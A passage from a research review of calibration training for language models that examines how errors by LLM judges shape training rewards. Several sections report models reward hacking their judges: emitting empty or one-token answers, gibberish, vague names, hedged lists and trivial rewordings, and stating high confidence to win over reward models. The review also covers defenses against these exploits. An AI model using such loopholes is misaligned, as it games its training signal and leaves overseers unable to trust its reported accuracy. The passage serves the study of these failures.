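| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.135 |
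| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.645 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.815 |

Exact match makes the model underconfident at every level. The language-model judge compresses the range of stated confidence to between a and 1 − b. This makes the model overconfident when p is below a/(a + b), which is one third here, and underconfident when p is higher.

Testing the model with the same judge hides this error. The judge accepts 64.5% of the answers given 64.5% confidence, so the measured ECE is zero even though 70% are right. In contrast, the model does not learn confidence based on agreement between samples from the judge's verdicts on correctness. An exact-match test makes a model with calibrated cluster shares look overconfident by 0.21 at p = 0.7.

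If a and b are the same for all answers, a developer can estimate them from a sample with human verdicts and correct the stated confidence with

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b).

For q = 0.645, this gives 0.595/0.85 = 0.7. Constant error rates also leave the ranking of answers unchanged, as long as a + b < 1.

In practice the rates vary, as the results for numbers and job titles suggest. Suppose exact match never rejects a right number but rejects half of all right job titles. A job title with a 70% chance of being right then gets a confidence of 0.35, which is lower than the confidence for a number with a 40% chance. This lowers discrimination, and no single correction can fix it. The model can also learn to phrase its answers like the references, which lowers b during training.

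### Long answers and code

Two long answers seldom agree on everything. If two biographies make the same ten kinds of claim and agree on each independently with probability 0.95, they agree on all ten only about 60% of the time. A yes-or-no judge would label the other 40% of pairs as different, and CSR would then give mostly accurate biographies less reward for agreement. Comparing individual sentences, as RLMF and LoVeC do, avoids this problem.

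Judges are also less reliable on long texts. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that entailment needs care when the texts are long. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to judge whether the two reasoning traces in each of 60 pairs, one in English and one in Chinese, used the same reasoning. Its rating matched the human majority in only 42% of cases, although it was within one step on the rating scale in 96%. In one pair, one trace ruled out every option of a multiple-choice question, while the other identified the answer directly. The annotators called the reasoning substantially different, but the judge called it the same. The annotators found the task hard too, with a pairwise agreement of 0.63.

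Training a classifier on human judgments can help with open-ended responses. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a small classifier trained on 1,000 labeled pairs agreed with people on 78% of new pairs. The older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1-mini, when prompted, agreed with people less often. An error rate of 22% is still high for a reward that depends on every pair in a group.

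For code, a trainer can run the programs and compare their outputs on the same inputs. Two programs can then count as equivalent even if they look quite different, whereas the syntax trees used by Puri and colleagues would separate them. But tests cover only some inputs, so programs that behave differently can also be counted as equivalent. For example, a program that doubles a number and one that squares it give the same results for 0 and 2.

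Some tasks have many right outputs, which makes comparing an answer with a reference harder than checking it directly. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for a graph that contains a cycle. Checking for a cycle is easy, but deciding whether two graphs have the same structure can be very hard. Direct checking is not enough for CSR, which also has to decide whether two rollouts agree. Two different graphs can both be right, and the agreement reward would then favor repeating one of them.

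## How can a model exploit the judge of meaning?

A judge's error rate on a fixed set of answers can understate the harm its errors do in training, because training changes the answers. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, each update can make that kind more common, so the judge errs more often while the reward rises. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without a plan to deceive, because GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average.

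### Random errors and exploitable errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty judges and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its rate. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if the probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. When a judge wrongly accepts answers with such a property, a model can exploit the error if it produces those answers often enough for training to reinforce the property.

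Random errors by the judge mostly slow learning. If a judge accepts wrong answers at rate *a* and rejects right ones at rate *b*, a wrong answer earns an average reward of *a* and a right one earns 1 − *b*. The difference is 1 − *a* − *b*, and right answers earn more as long as this difference is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) builds a theory of noisy training on this quantity.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested random errors on programming problems by sometimes reversing every test result in a rollout group. At error rates of up to 20%, Qwen3-8B's average score stayed within one point of its score when trained without errors, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of more than four points. Reversing the results of individual rollouts at the same rate did more damage.

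Systematic errors can be far worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used checkers that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with one trigger word and 0.6% with another. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

It also matters whether the judge makes the same mistake on many questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a judge that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each question had a different accepted wrong answer, but averaged 16.0% when all 64 had the same one. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, rejecting an answer on one question makes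 that answer less likely on the others too. One of the ten runs accounts for much of the 16.0% average, but at a higher learning rate all ten runs amplified the shared mistake.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these responses even though it had a reference answer for every question.

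They then tested several judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses without content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. The last two judges in the table were trained to compare answers with references.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
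| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such weakness in Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted only 0.4% of the empty symbols tested. The prompt probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues didn't show the question to judges without special training, while Zhao and colleagues did. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the same judge's acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Removing the question also has a drawback for factual answers, because whether two answers match can depend on what was asked.

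### Reward and accuracy drift apart

Hand-written rules are harder to exploit, but they miss correct answers in unfamiliar formats. In tests by Huang and colleagues, more than 99% of the mathematical answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules recognized only 86% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they recognized fewer than 60%.

Huang and colleagues therefore had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with both the rules and this judge, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. After they fine-tuned the judge, it recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

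Training was less successful with the better judge. After about 450 updates, the judge's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the model's answers fell. The model had started to produce single symbols or long strings of gibberish. Even its best checkpoint reached only 55.6%.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) explains how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. It defines a faulty pattern's exposure as the rate at which the model produces the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 rollouts per update, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about six times. One that appears in 0.3% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded less than once on average.

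In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, models first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. They first exploited the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues also compared the two small judges from the earlier study. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but models exploited it in all three runs on hard questions, compared with one of three for the original.

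Lyu and colleagues made exploitation more likely in these experiments by first training the model to produce the faulty patterns. Before this training, the model almost never produced them, and control runs that skipped it showed no exploitation within 300 updates. Exploitation also occurred only on hard questions, where few rollouts earn a reward, so an accepted fake has a large advantage. CSR's closed-book training resembles this hard setting, since its three main models initially answered only 19% to 25% of HotpotQA questions correctly.

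The drift can also be gradual. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training judges with a panel of other models on medical and science questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel considered about 39% of the credit undeserved at the start, and that share rose by about 25 points. The panel's score for the trained model peaked at update 200, but with a stronger judge the score kept improving until the end of training.

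### A preference for confident wording

The way an answer states its confidence can also bias a judge. Many chat models learn from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave reward models two copies of the same response, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3.

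The reward model ArmoRM scored the confident copy of a response higher in 2,884 of 2,973 cases when people had preferred the response, and in 2,598 of 2,972 cases when they had rejected it. An appendix in the earlier preprint of *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports this bias in every reward model tested, though its strength varied. Training against such a model encourages high stated confidence on every answer, whereas a plain correctness reward does not depend on stated confidence.

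Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections that need no reference answers. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone, removes the confidence statement before scoring, and then adjusts the score r to

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where m is a running average of past scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains a point at full confidence and loses a point at zero confidence.

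PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model earns the most reward by stating either 0% or 100%. This means it is not a proper scoring rule, and the results reflect this. For Llama-3-8B with written reasoning, average ECE over six datasets was 0.30 after ordinary training, 0.26 with PPO-M and 0.21 with PPO-C. AUROC stayed between 0.57 and 0.58 in all three, so PPO-M and PPO-C made the model less overconfident but didn't improve how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

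Later methods such as RLCR and Rewarding Doubt avoid the reward model's bias toward certain wording by comparing the model's stated confidence with a judgment of whether its answer is correct. The reward formula can still introduce its own bias. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that favored overconfidence and others that favored underconfidence, and found that training tended to produce the corresponding bias.

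### Vague answers that match everything

Rewards for agreement give a model more ways to exploit the judge, because the judge also determines which rollouts match each other. Suppose one rollout in the *Frankenstein* group answers only "Shelley" instead of "Lord Byron", and the judge matches it with both Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley. The table shows CSR's total rewards with a weight of 1.

| Rollouts | If the judge accepts "Shelley" as right | If it does not |
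|---|---|---|
| 3 × Mary Shelley | 1.429 | 1.429 |
| 3 × Percy Shelley | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Shelley | 1.857 | 0.143 |
| John Polidori | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The vague answer earns the most in the group if the judge accepts it as right and the least if it doesn't. CSR therefore prevents models from exploiting vagueness only if the comparison with the reference is strict. An answer such as "a writer", which could be accepted for many questions, would be the kind of shared mistake that Li, Pandey and Chen found training could amplify.

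EMPO has no such safeguard because it rewards agreement without a reference answer. If every rollout gave the same vague answer, each would earn the maximum reward. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* acknowledges that its objective may permit trivial solutions. RLMF is less vulnerable because its faithfulness reward is highest when stated confidence equals consistency, whether consistency is high or low. But the model can still earn the highest reward by writing sentences that contradict nothing and always stating 100% confidence.

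None of these studies reports vague answers taking over a calibration run, so this failure remains hypothetical, but related failures have occurred. In *KnowRL* (2025), where a model writes tasks and earns reward for consensus about them, the model drifted toward tasks that were too simple or too complex. *KnowRL* countered this by filtering out near-duplicates, certain keywords and unnatural text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), which optimized prompts automatically without training the model, one prompt scored 0.80 on a consistency reward by telling the model to repeat its previous answer even if it was wrong.

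### Answers with several candidates

A model could also hedge by naming several people. Suppose it gives Mary Shelley a 50% chance of being a book's author and Percy Shelley 30%. Under RLCR, a calibrated answer that has probability p of passing the check earns p² on average. Naming Mary alone therefore earns 0.25, while naming both earns 0.64 if the judge accepts any list that contains the right name. A stated confidence of 80% would be calibrated by that judge's standard, but the user still wouldn't know who wrote the book.

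In CSR, such a list could raise both parts of the reward, as "Shelley" does, because it could pass the correctness check and match rollouts that name either person. Language-model judges sometimes accept lists, and one accepted the five professions in the study by Ho and colleagues. But that was an evaluation, and there is no comparable report from calibration training. The nearest training case in the survey by Gupta and Joshi comes from logic puzzles that require a general rule. The checker tested only the labels that the rule produced, and one trained model listed labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

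### Trivial variation

CSR rewards wrong answers for differing from one another, so a judge that is too strict about equivalence can reward a model for rewording the same wrong answer. If seven rollouts wrongly answer "Percy Shelley" and the eighth answers "the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley", a judge that treats these as different answers gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65. "Oscar Wilde" earned the same advantage over "George Carlin", but those answers named different people. If all eight rollouts worded Shelley's name differently and the judge counted each wording as a separate answer, every rollout would earn the full calibration reward.

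Semantic entropy computed with that judge would then give a confidence of 1/8. This low confidence would be useful as long as the model varied its wording only when it was wrong. But it would depend on the judge, and with another judge that treated the wordings as equivalent, the confidence would be 1.

Models have exploited other rewards in similar ways. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained for correctness and diversity on GSM8K gave the right answer and then added irrelevant text to increase its diversity score. When the experimenters weighted diversity by the response's similarity to the question, the model switched to random text superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward model scored the whole response. In *MAPoRL* (2025), which trains several models to collaborate, models added stray tokens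 or punctuation after their final answers.

CSR's published examples suggest that the trained model's answers do differ in meaning. For the vulgarity quotation, the trained Llama named eleven different people, and no reasonable judge would treat those names as the same answer. But there are too few examples to show how much of the disagreement on other questions is only in the wording.

### Defenses and their evidence

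**Training the judge on fake answers.** Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to make Master-RM-7B. It agreed with human verdicts about as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90. Most of the protection came from the ordinary examples. Training on them alone, which produced Multi-sub RM, reduced acceptance of empty answers from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the fragments reduced it to 0.1%. The test didn't include vague answers or lists.

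Blocking a known pattern may only shift exploitation to another one. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the first pattern the model had exploited, the model exploited a different one, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 updates later.

A misleading answer has more opportunity to influence a judge's verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues repeated their training with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without written reasoning. The reward from xVerify-3B stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o throughout training, and accuracy didn't collapse.

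*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model based on an evaluator's answers to questions such as whether the model's solution was correct. Accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for either 10% or 1% of the prompts prevented this. This helps methods without references, such as EMPO, more than CSR, which already has a reference for every question.

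**A different judge for evaluation.** Huang and colleagues could detect the drift in their experiment with GPT-4o because it had no part in the reward. They had checked its judgments against those of two people on 1,000 answers and found a kappa of 0.93. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models provide only about as much information as two independent votes. CSR used one judge throughout. Wholesale exploitation would have pushed measured accuracy toward 100%, but the three main CSR models scored between 24% and 30% on HotpotQA, so any exploitation must have been milder.

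CSR's prompt asks for a short answer, which leaves less room for padding and lists, but a model can still give a single symbol or a vague name. For multiple-choice reasoning, *CLARity* (2025) first trains a model to discuss each option explicitly, because small models that judge consistency miss contradictions in less structured text.

**Human audits.** Lyu and colleagues compared their hidden answer checker with a person's verdicts on 200 responses. The two agreed on 195, and the other five were right answers in the wrong format. An audit of this size would easily find a widespread exploit, but it has a 13% chance of missing one that affects 1% of answers. Auditors of CSR would also need to read whole rollout groups, because a single answer can't show trivial variation between answers.

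Yu and colleagues still found CSR's gains when they measured confidence with the three SIMBA UQ scores, which were not used in training and rely on word overlap instead of the judge. But rewording a wrong answer also reduces word overlap, so these scores can't rule out that the gains come from trivial variation. A better test would cluster only the wrong answers with a more lenient judge and check whether they still disagree.
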